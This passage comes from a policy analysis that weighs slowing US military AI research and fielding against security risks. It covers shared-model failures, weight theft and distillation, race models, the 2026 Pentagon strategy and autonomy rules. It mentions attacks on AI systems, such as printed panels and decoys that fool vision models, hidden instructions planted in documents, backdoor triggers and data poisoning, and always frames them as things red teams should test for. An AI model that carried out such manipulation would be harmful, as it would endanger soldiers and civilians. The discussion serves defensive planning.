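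Starting weapon programmes later could mean earlier delivery. The Pentagon's defenders can object that it is usually too slow already. Large programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and soldiers use older equipment while they wait. GAO agrees that delivery is too slow, but blames part of the delay on programmes that start too early. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 fast-track programmes began with technologies that were not ready, and GAO wants programmes to develop such technologies separately first. GAO was writing about technical maturity in general, but a vision model that nobody has yet tried to fool could reasonably count as immature.

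### One flaw in many systems

Armed forces can save money by building several systems on one model, but those systems then share the model's weaknesses. An enemy who learns to defeat one system can try the same method on all of them at once. This is a reason to test a model thoroughly before putting it into many systems.

Suppose a force has ten systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of being disabled by an attack, and needs at least six of them for its mission. The table compares two extremes, one in which the systems fail independently and one in which they share a model and all fail together.

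| Outcome | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems disabled | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one system | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of losing five or more, so that the mission fails | 0.16% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The average loss is the same, but with the shared model the mission fails about 60 times as often. Real forces fall somewhere between the two columns. Copies of one model may differ in version or use different sensors, and an enemy may not be able to reach them all. Separate models can also share weaknesses, though how often is uncertain. Attacks carried over well from one model to another in RAND's 2022 experiment, but poorly in Xie and colleagues' tests on recorded video.

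The best reply is that a shared model lets the force pool its security money. In the Gordon–Loeb example used earlier, an attack on an unprotected system succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If ten programmes each spend $10 million on protecting their own model, the success rate falls to 20 per cent. If they pool the $100 million to protect one shared model, it falls to 3.6 per cent.

The chance of mission failure is then nearly the same, at 3.3 per cent with separate models and 3.6 per cent with the shared one, while sharing cuts the average number of disabled systems from 2 to 0.36. Sharing is the better choice on these numbers, but only if the force spends the pooled money on security. If it uses sharing to cut security spending to $10 million in total, the mission fails 20 per cent of the time.

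A force worried that systems sharing a model could all fail in the same way should therefore limit how many receive a new model until red teams have attacked it. It could also keep a different model in reserve. Neither measure requires less capability research, and keeping a reserve model requires more of it.

### Capability that leaks to rivals

If a rival can steal research results for much less than they cost to produce, some of the research at a poorly secured laboratory benefits that rival. Anyone who accepts this and sees a rival's gain as a loss to their own side has a reason to slow research until the laboratory can protect its results. Delaying fielding alone would not be enough, because a thief can copy a model before it is fielded.

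RAND (2024) shows why stealing the parameters of an advanced AI model is attractive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, while running a model of that kind costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief pays only the running costs and can remove any restrictions the developer imposed. RAND counts at least one leak, and possibly a second, of a model that was then among the best in the world, and nobody can undo such a leak.

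A model's parameters are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. The ideas behind the model are harder to protect because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways such ideas can leak, including conference talks and casual conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of ideas could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

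Basic protection for these ideas imposes little burden, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. But protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, government vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and on whom they may talk to. People who can't discuss their work with colleagues make slower progress, so a laboratory that adopted these measures would slow its capability research even if its budget stayed the same.

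Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, engineers put many questions to a strong model and train their own model on its answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Many developers use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models.

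Distillation is a weaker argument than theft for slowing military capability work. It requires access to a model's answers, which an army can keep on a closed network. If the Pentagon cut its research, Chinese companies could still query American commercial models. Limits on who may use those models, and how much, would address the problem more directly.

The reply to the argument from theft is that research can still be worth doing when some of it leaks. Let V be the value of a project to the force that pays for it, C its cost, q the chance that a rival obtains the results, and H the harm if that happens. The project is worth funding if:

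V − C > qH

Suppose V is $100 million, C is $40 million, and a rival would gain as much as the force does, so H is also $100 million. The project is then worthwhile unless the chance of theft exceeds 60 per cent. If H were $200 million, the limit would be 30 per cent. H could exceed V if the rival can put the result into service sooner, or if the result suits the rival's forces better. Better software for cheap attack drones, for example, might do more for a country with thousands of them than for one that relies on a few expensive ships.

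Even then, spending more on security may be better than cancelling the project. With H equal to V and a 70 per cent chance of theft, the project loses $10 million on average. If another $10 million of security cut the chance of theft to 30 per cent, the project would instead gain $20 million on average. The formula also exaggerates the harm from theft if the rival would soon have made the same discovery anyway. In that case, cancelling the project gives up its benefits and denies the rival very little. Opponents of slowing also rely heavily on arguments about how rivals would respond to a slowdown, which is a separate question.

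### Tools that units come to depend on

An AI tool should be checked for serious flaws before it is fielded, while commanders can still easily do without it. Once a unit has reorganised its work around the tool and let older skills lapse, switching it off leaves the unit worse off than if it had never had it. Commanders will then be reluctant to withdraw the tool, even after somebody finds a serious flaw.

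This could happen with Maven, where staff used to planning a strike in minutes would have to go back to a process that took hours or days, possibly with fewer people. Older weapons provide indirect evidence of the same problem. GAO found in 2018 that some weapons operate for long periods with known vulnerabilities, sometimes for good reasons. It also concluded that the Pentagon probably has "an entire generation of systems" built without adequate attention to cybersecurity. These systems can endanger new ones connected to them, so the consequences of an early decision can last for decades.

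Testing an AI tool before fielding it can avoid the higher cost of withdrawing it later. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a red team will find a flaw serious enough to force withdrawal, and that withdrawal costs $5 million before fielding and $50 million afterwards, when staff need retraining and old procedures have to be restored. Testing first saves 20 per cent of the $45 million difference, or $9 million on average. The force would have to weigh that saving against what soldiers lose while they wait for the tool.

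However, dependence is partly a matter of choice. A unit can practise regularly without the tool, as it does without radio or satellite navigation, and keep enough trained people to manage if the tool fails. A small trial also exposes problems that laboratory tests would miss. Both points favour fielding in stages over a long wait. The first few units could use the system while keeping their old procedures, and the rest would receive it only after the trial and the red-team tests. The risk of dependence is no reason to cut research, since nobody depends on a system that is still in the laboratory.

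### False alarms in a crisis

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early version of the argument about escalation in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. He accepted that the United States has strong reasons to seek better technology than its adversaries, but warned that superiority "is not synonymous with security". Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, he expected complex and opaque new technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage, and effects that emerge only when systems interact. Rival armies can't test their systems against each other in advance, so some of those effects would first appear in a confrontation.

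Manipulation makes the danger worse. Suppose a model monitors a rival's bases for signs of an attack, and the rival is preparing one on 1 day in 1,000. The model raises the alarm on 95 per cent of those days and on 0.1 per cent of ordinary days, so about half of its alarms are genuine. The rival then starts using decoys, which cause false alarms on another 1 per cent of ordinary days. Now only 8 per cent of alarms are genuine. A commander who doesn't know about the decoys will still assume that about half of the alarms are genuine, and may put forces on alert or strike first.

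Operators can also ignore warnings that are correct. In one test that GAO reviewed in 2018, software correctly detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. A rival could produce false alarms until operators stopped believing them, and then attack.

A second source of information removes most of this risk. If the commander waits for confirmation from another sensor that is just as accurate, is not fooled by the decoys, and makes its errors independently, about 99 per cent of alarms confirmed this way are genuine. However, requiring both to agree means missing about 10 per cent of real preparations, compared with 5 per cent for the model alone. Commanders could impose this rule without slowing any research. But sensors sometimes fail together, and in a crisis there may be no time to wait for the second one.

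A slowdown by one side would also leave the other side's faulty systems in place. Danzig himself does not advocate less military AI, and he argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Pentagon's rigid structure leads it to give too little weight to both cyber operations and AI. The escalation argument is best read as a case for keeping AI out of warning and nuclear command roles until testers have seriously tried to deceive it. The argument has little bearing on a model that predicts when truck engines will need repair.

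### When research itself should wait

The case for delaying fielding is strongest where a mistake is hard to reverse, as with a system whose hardware can't easily change, a model that will go into many weapons at once, or software that commanders use to judge whether an attack is coming. It is reasonable to require that such systems pass a red-team test before they are fielded. Design work should also wait until the contract includes security requirements, since adding them later means renegotiating the price.

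The Pentagon could reasonably postpone an individual project if theft is likely, a rival would gain more from the results than the United States would, and the rival is unlikely to reach them soon on its own. Few projects will meet all three conditions, and officials can only guess how soon a rival would get there alone. Even when a project does meet them, moving the work to a more secure laboratory would usually be better than stopping it. A general cut in capability research would need much better evidence.

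A broad cut could also harm security. Engineers who build a vision model learn where it fails, and red teams need realistic models to attack. If the Pentagon stopped that work while commercial laboratories continued, it would end up buying models its staff understood less well.

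## What is the case against slowing capability work?

While a military waits for better security, a rival may pull ahead, and soldiers go without tools that would have worked. Opponents of slowing military AI argue that these harms outweigh the risk from insecure systems. Their case is strong against a general cut in research, because commercial laboratories and foreign armies would continue their work. It is weaker against a two-month delay to test one weapon, except in wartime, when a delay that long can lead to many deaths.

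### What the Pentagon ordered in January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the clearest official version of this argument in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade, and he is counting on American strengths in computing and private capital and on two decades of operational data that no other military could reproduce. Because companies improve their models so quickly, he expects the advantage to go to whichever force adopts and updates them fastest. He concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

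Taken literally, that phrase concerns whether models pursue the goals their users intend, not whether an enemy can tamper with them. But the orders that follow it directly affect security. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, including problems with test and evaluation and with the authorisation to operate, the formal approval a system needs to run on a military network. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech three days later that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks".

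| Order | Time allowed | Likely effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the newest commercial models | 30 days from public release | Brings suppliers' latest fixes, but leaves little time to look for new weaknesses |
| Demonstrate seven "pace-setting" projects to users | Six months | Security work competes with a fixed demonstration date |
| Justify any refusal to share data with the AI office | Seven days | More people and programs can reach, copy or corrupt training data |
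| Hold a "Barrier Removal Board" | Monthly | Officials can waive the department's own test rules |

The effects in the last column are inferences, since Hegseth did not estimate how the orders would affect security. The board cannot waive requirements set by law, including the AI security policy and the model assessments in the 2026 authorization act. It could still waive stricter rules that the department had added on its own.

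Hegseth also tied funding to speed. The AI office must report monthly on how quickly the seven projects deploy and update their tools, and rank other AI projects by speed and impact. Later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. None of these measures covers how hard a system is to attack. A manager who stops for a month to fix a weakness will therefore look worse in the monthly report than one who leaves it.

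The law firm Holland & Knight predicts in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that the department will keep demanding strict cybersecurity from its contractors. But the preference for speed extends well beyond one memorandum. The Department of the Navy has a strategy to "out-learn" adversaries by deploying AI rapidly, and NSPM-11 dropped its predecessor's layered reviews before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

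Hegseth's claim that one risk outweighs the other would be more convincing with an estimate of either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that Cold War analysts of nuclear systems set thresholds for acceptable risk that people still use to judge defence systems. Governments have agreed on no similar thresholds for AI. Without them, an official can argue that waiting is worse, whatever a test reveals.

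### Would China wait?

There is no public sign that China would stop if the United States did. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of Chinese military purchasing documents that found sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. It also cites a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited, and if that is right, China is acquiring wartime data without fighting a war.

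How far ahead the United States is depends on the measure. Epoch AI's "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not national totals. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the 2026 Stanford AI Index put it at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

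The computing gap matters most for large language models. Training a recognition model for a small drone takes so little computing that a chip shortage would hardly delay it. An American pause would therefore be least risky for systems that China lacks the chips to train, and most risky for cheap drones, which China can build in large numbers.

Chinese defence experts also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report for Georgetown's CSET. The experts worried that AI systems were hard to trust, that military networks were open to cyberattack, and that the armed forces lacked good data and ways of testing. Published doubts may lag behind what units are doing, and officers sometimes stress a weakness to win money for fixing it. Still, if Chinese commanders hesitate to rely on AI for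 these reasons, a short American delay for testing gives them less of an opening than talk of a race implies.

The pace of American work also affects the pace of Chinese work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so racing may not serve its own interests. The argument is weaker for weapons already in mass production, since China has reasons to build drones whatever the Pentagon does. It is stronger for AI in warning systems and nuclear command, where fear of the other side's speed is a large part of each side's motive.

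### Learning by using

Advocates of early use argue that soldiers find problems that testers overlook. For example, a drone might miss 40 per cent of tanks when it enters service and receive an update every two weeks that removes a tenth of the remaining misses. After 12 weeks it would miss 21 per cent. An identical drone held back for testing might get such an update only every four weeks, because testers supply fewer examples. It would still miss 29 per cent when it reached a unit after 12 weeks.

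The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an enemy can make a weapon obsolete. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6 per cent. Patt estimated that a new weapon is most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Excalibur does not depend on AI, but if an enemy adapts to drone software at a similar speed, a force that takes two months to approve each update will always be flying an outdated version.

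That argument supports approving updates quickly, but not fielding the first version untested. Fast updates also create a new target, because an enemy who breaks into the delivery channel can reach every drone in the force within hours. A force that updates every two weeks therefore needs signed software more than one that updates once a year.

Soldiers learn less about deliberate attacks from using a system than they do about its ordinary mistakes. They notice when a drone mislabels a snow-covered tank, but not a backdoor whose trigger the enemy is saving for the start of a war, so 12 weeks of peacetime flying would not reveal it. The enemy also learns from every drone that comes down on its side of the front. A red team is the only cheap way to discover such an attack before the enemy uses it. But if RAND is right that many attempts to hide from aerial cameras cost more than they achieve,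 a long delay to guard against them gains little.

### When delay costs lives

Delaying a system that works can kill people. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 vehicles built to withstand mines and roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until 2007, and its inspector general later criticised the Marine Corps for failing to act on the request. Other armies had used mine-resistant vehicles for decades, so the delay produced little useful knowledge. The case shows the danger of delay in general, but it is a poor guide to AI systems that nobody has yet tried to fool.

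Planners can compare the two dangers directly. Let a be the number of lives a system would save each month, t the length of the test in months, p the chance that the test finds a flaw that engineers can then fix, and h the number of deaths the flaw would otherwise cause. Testing first saves lives if:

p × h > a × t

If a system would save three soldiers a month, delaying it two months for testing would lose six lives. If a flaw would kill 40 people, the test would save more lives than the delay loses only if it has a better than 15 per cent chance of finding one. In peacetime the same system might save nobody during those two months, and the test would cost only money. The best time for a long test is therefore before a war. A force that postpones testing in peacetime may have to choose in wartime between an unproven system and none.

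The formula leaves out partial measures such as fielding in stages, which are often better than either choice. It also weights soldiers and civilians equally only if planners count both in h. An insecure targeting system may protect its own side's troops while endangering the people they mistake for the enemy.

### A pause that leaves the technology running

Commercial laboratories set the pace of most AI development. The Pentagon's January strategy relies on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment. Even if that means only $200 billion, the department's 2027 request for AI research and development equals about 1 per cent of it. Halving the request would barely change how fast language models improve, but the armed forces would adopt them later.

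Some military research has no commercial substitute. No consumer product needs a model that distinguishes types of tanks in infrared, or one that works while an enemy jams it. Cutting this research would slow the technology itself, at least in the United States, and would set back capabilities that rivals are also developing. Cutting military research is therefore an unattractive way to gain time for security, because it would be largely ineffective where companies do the same work and harmful where they don't.

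Security research also becomes outdated if it keeps testing old models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, hidden instructions were far less effective against the newer Fable 5 than against GPT-4.1. A laboratory that kept testing only GPT-4.1 would have spent its money on attacks that hardly work on the newer model, and missed any new weaknesses that came with Fable 5's greater abilities. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, one American official or expert complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

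But researchers can study a new model without putting it into service. A ministry can buy access for its red teams on the day of release and give the model to fighting units later. Some knowledge also lasts, since prompt injection and printed patterns have remained problems for years. The ageing argument is therefore an objection to stopping capability research or denying red teams current models, but not to delaying fielding.

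### What race models show

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the standard model of a race in which safety slows competitors down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it compactly. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

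With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage, Δ:

leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The follower would take that gamble, because a victory with a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster is better for it than certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, at which point the follower could not win even with no safety. The leader then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

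| Lead | Situation | Leader's safety | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.6 | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.3 | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.3 | A failure benefits the rival | 0.65 | 35% |

A larger lead lets the leader be more careful, which gives some support to people who want the United States to stay ahead. It also suggests that a country with a comfortable lead should give up part of it to improve security. In this example, less hostility also lets the leader be more careful.

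The last row changes one of the original assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a disaster that hurts everybody, such as losing control of a very powerful AI. But when an enemy defeats an insecure drone, the drone's owner loses and the enemy gains, so the last row gives the whole prize to the rival if a system fails. Each team then has much less reason to cut corners, because rushing to win may hand the rival the prize, and the chance of failure falls by half. Race models built around a shared disaster therefore exaggerate the pressure to neglect protection against enemies. They fit the danger of accidental escalation better, since both sides would suffer from it.

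Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and e is 1, disaster occurs 67 per cent of the time when both teams know the numbers and 50 per cent of the time when neither knows even its own. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that information can raise or lower the danger, because rivals who learn that they are far apart can be more careful, while those who learn that they are close take less care over safety. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

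Hegseth describes a race that will continue "for the foreseeable future", so being two months ahead with one drone brings only a temporary advantage. That weakens the incentive to abandon safety, unless officials wrongly believe that the next system will decide the race.

Newer models differ on whether a bigger shared danger makes competitors slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has a more hopeful result. It models two firms that continually adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. When the hazard is low, they race and cannot sustain a joint slower pace. A higher hazard, faster safety progress or more patience favours slowing together, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

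Better protection can encourage more risk-taking. If a drone fails on 10 per cent of missions, a commander who flies 100 missions should expect 10 failures. If engineers halve the failure rate and the commander responds by flying 300 missions, the expected number rises to 15. The extra missions may well be worth it, but a ministry that funds security to reduce failures could end up with more of them. In some race models, competing states also respond to better protection by taking more risks.

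All these models leave out things that matter in a defence budget. They treat a country as a single decision-maker, and most assume that more safety always means less speed, although safety measures such as signed files and supplier records barely slow a drone. They also don't account for soldiers refusing to use a tool they distrust. Their numbers illustrate incentives but cannot predict what China or the United States will do.

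Findings about competition and speed may apply better to the Pentagon's own programmes than to its rivalry with China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises research by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. Hegseth's strategy creates such a contest inside the department, with small competing teams and a monthly ranking. The Pentagon controls that ranking and could add a red-team score to it next month without asking China for anything in return.

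### Could states slow down together?

If both sides slowed, neither would have to fear falling behind. In September 2026 the United States and China took a small step towards talks, agreeing to a new dialogue that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no limit on what either side may build. Within a week, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

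The two presidents went a little further in November. After their meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The pledge would also do little for security by itself, because an officer could still wrongly approve a strike on the advice of a manipulated model.

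An agreement to slow down would need some way to catch cheating, and the difficulty depends on what the two sides promise.

| Promise | What inspectors would have to check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the largest training runs | Chips and electricity use in data centres | Small military models need few chips, and armies can rent civilian computers |
| Hold back a type of autonomous weapon | The software on deployed weapons | An update can add the banned function in minutes |
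| Test every system before fielding it | Test plans, results and the testers' independence | The results would show a rival how to attack the system |
| Require human approval for strikes | Control software and records of past strikes | A force could remove the requirement once a war begins |

An agreement to slow military AI work would be hard to verify because software is much harder to inspect than buildings or power lines. Inspectors could count tanks and missiles under older arms agreements because a tank takes months to build and is hard to hide, whereas a copy of a model fits on a portable drive. A limit on large data centres would be the easiest to check, but it would also restrict civilian AI and leave most drone software unaffected.

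Imperfect inspection can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a country would gain $100 million of military advantage from an undetected breach, but lose $300 million in sanctions and trust if caught. Inspectors then need only a better than 25 per cent chance of catching it. If the country expects the breach to win a war, no realistic penalty is large enough. Agreements are therefore more plausible for systems that both sides fear, such as AI in nuclear command, than for ones that either side hopes will be decisive.

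*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a joint pace. But a government that reveals its capabilities to build trust may also discover that the race is close, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' analysis encourages both sides to hurry. Exchanging test methods avoids some of this problem, because each side could show how it checks for poisoned data without revealing what it found.

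Unlike an arms limit, security testing benefits a military even if its rival refuses to do the same, because a drone that an enemy can't fool is more useful to the force that owns it. The need for verification is therefore a serious objection to slowing research jointly, but it hardly applies to testing one's own weapons.

### What national security professionals think

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They invited 350 people through professional networks and referrals, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of those who completed it, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The group was based entirely in the United States and included retired generals and former senior Pentagon officials.

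One question asked how they would balance the speed of AI development against safety.

| Preference | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean towards speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean towards safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the result as leaning slightly towards caution. The two safety answers add up to 32 per cent and the two speed answers to 29 per cent, a difference of three or four people. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part. The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligent AI. These professionals seem divided, and very few seem to share the Pentagon's official position in its strongest form.

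*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey, reports that 61 per cent judged the risk of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people to be at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership. That figure needs caution because it represents only about 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both of the underlying questions. A catastrophe of that kind also has little to do with whether a printed panel fools a drone.

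Other answers bear more directly on the choice facing a defence budget. Security weaknesses in AI systems were among the top three AI threats to national security for 39 per cent of respondents. Speed of response was the most common answer, at 59 per cent, to a question about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. Many of the same people must therefore want faster institutions without wanting less safety. In written comments, some said slow purchasing and a fear of failure held back useful tools, and one predicted that the military with "the highest learning rate" would win even with slightly worse AI.

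Respondents rated how well various measures would reduce catastrophic risk on a five-point scale. Testing and evaluation received one of the top two scores from 74 per cent, the highest share for any measure, while international coordination ranked last. Even so, 61 per cent wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. Several attached conditions, mostly because they doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

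## Could only some systems be made to wait?

A defence ministry can hold back an autonomous weapon while letting a tool that orders spare parts go ahead. The Pentagon has had a rule of this kind since 2012. Waiting makes most sense when an attack on the system would do great harm, testers could find the weakness within a few months, and engineers could not easily fix it once the system was in service. The Pentagon's rule is instead based on how freely a weapon can use force, so it doesn't cover software that influences decisions about strikes but doesn't fire weapons itself.

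### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a system would bring B dollars of military value each month. Testing it for T months before fielding lowers the probability of a successful attack from p₀ to p₁, and a successful attack would cost L. Waiting is worthwhile if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > B × T

If testing lowers the probability of a $400 million loss from 0.30 to 0.10, it avoids an expected loss of $80 million. If the system's benefit is $10 million a month, the limit on waiting is eight months.

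A programme that waits the full eight months gives up exactly as much as it gains. The best wait is shorter, because testers usually try the most likely attacks first and most of the improvement comes early. In the table below, the probability falls to 0.17 after two months, 0.13 after four and 0.10 after eight.

| Period of testing | Expected loss avoided | Benefit given up | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
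| Months 1 and 2 | $52 million | $20 million | Gain of $32 million |
| Months 3 and 4 | $16 million | $20 million | Loss of $4 million |
| Months 5 to 8 | $12 million | $40 million | Loss of $28 million |

On these figures the programme should field the system after two months.

The answer changes again if engineers can repair the system during use, because the programme could then field it at once, keep testing, and send out fixes when they are ready. Suppose the system will serve for 40 months and the extra 0.20 of risk is spread evenly across them. Each month of use without the fixes adds 0.005 to the probability of a successful attack, or $2 million of expected loss, but brings $10 million of benefit. Even a short wait would therefore be a mistake, unless the enemy were likely to strike early, with all the extra risk falling in less than the first eight months.

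Updates can't undo some kinds of harm, such as the theft of a model's parameters. If updates could remove half of the extra risk in the example, the limit would be about 4.4 months.

In wartime, a month of use may be worth far more. If the benefit rises to $60 million a month, the original limit of eight months falls to 40 days. But a failure may also cost more, and the enemy has more reason to cause one. If the loss triples to $1.2 billion, the limit rises to four months. War therefore shortens the justified wait only if the system's usefulness grows faster than the expected harm from an attack. That is likely for a drone that finds enemy artillery, but much less likely for software that tells commanders whether a nuclear attack has begun.

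Officials would have to guess most of these numbers, but the formula still makes people on both sides state what they believe. Anyone who wants to delay this system for a year in peacetime has to argue that testing would avoid more than $120 million of expected loss.

### Sorting systems by the harm they could do

A ministry can't run this calculation carefully for hundreds of systems, so it needs a rough way to sort them. Two useful criteria are how much harm a manipulated system could cause and whether people would have a chance to undo that harm. The evidence listed in the last column of the table is a proposal based on the attacks and defences described earlier.

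| Use | Possible result of an attack | Chance to undo it | Evidence before fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, such as predicting engine repairs | Parts arrive late or in the wrong place | Good, if staff still check stocks | Supplier records, access controls and a working manual procedure |
| Intelligence summaries | A briefing omits or invents a brigade | Good, if somebody checks the originals before acting | A trial with hidden instructions planted in documents, and links from each claim to its source |
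| Target recognition, with a person deciding | An officer approves a strike on a civilian truck | None after the strike | Outdoor tests with printed panels and decoys, including how often the model mistakes civilians for targets |
| Autonomous attack | A weapon strikes the wrong target with nobody choosing it | Very little | The same outdoor tests, an outside red team, and proof that operators can stop the weapon and engineers can repair it quickly |

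A logistics tool might need only a few weeks of testing. If an attack on it would cost $10 million, testing lowers the probability of an attack by the same 0.20, and the tool saves $2 million a month, then testing is worth a delay of at most one month.

The categories depend on how people use a system, which can change after it is fielded. A summary that one analyst reads out of curiosity is fairly harmless, but the same summary may later help to choose targets. A model that predicts engine failures could ground a whole fleet on the first day of a war if an enemy had poisoned its data. Officials should therefore sort each system by the most serious decision that relies on it, and sort it again when a unit finds a new use for it.

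### Which weapons already have to wait

The main American rule is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the purchasing chief for the second.

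Before development, these officials check that the design includes protection against tampering and that there is a plan for testing the weapon against an enemy who interferes with it. Before fielding, they check the test results. They also have to see a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data and surroundings, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. In the break-even calculation, that demonstration justifies a shorter wait, because a flaw the testers miss will do damage for less time.

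The directive covers deliberate attacks on AI more fully than the security sections of the 2026 authorization act, which do not name evasion attacks. It requires the armed services to design AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and it lists decoys and supplier infiltration among the causes of failure. A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

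Many systems are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects rather than people. These weapons still have to pass realistic tests. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon, so an unarmed reconnaissance drone could enter service without a senior review even if a painted panel fooled it every time.

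This gap is one reason for a dispute over definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the review closer to the decisions that matter but would add a lot of work for the same few officials. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update.

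The senior review may have delayed very little so far. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet gone through it because none had needed to. Either no programme had been autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or officials had granted waivers.

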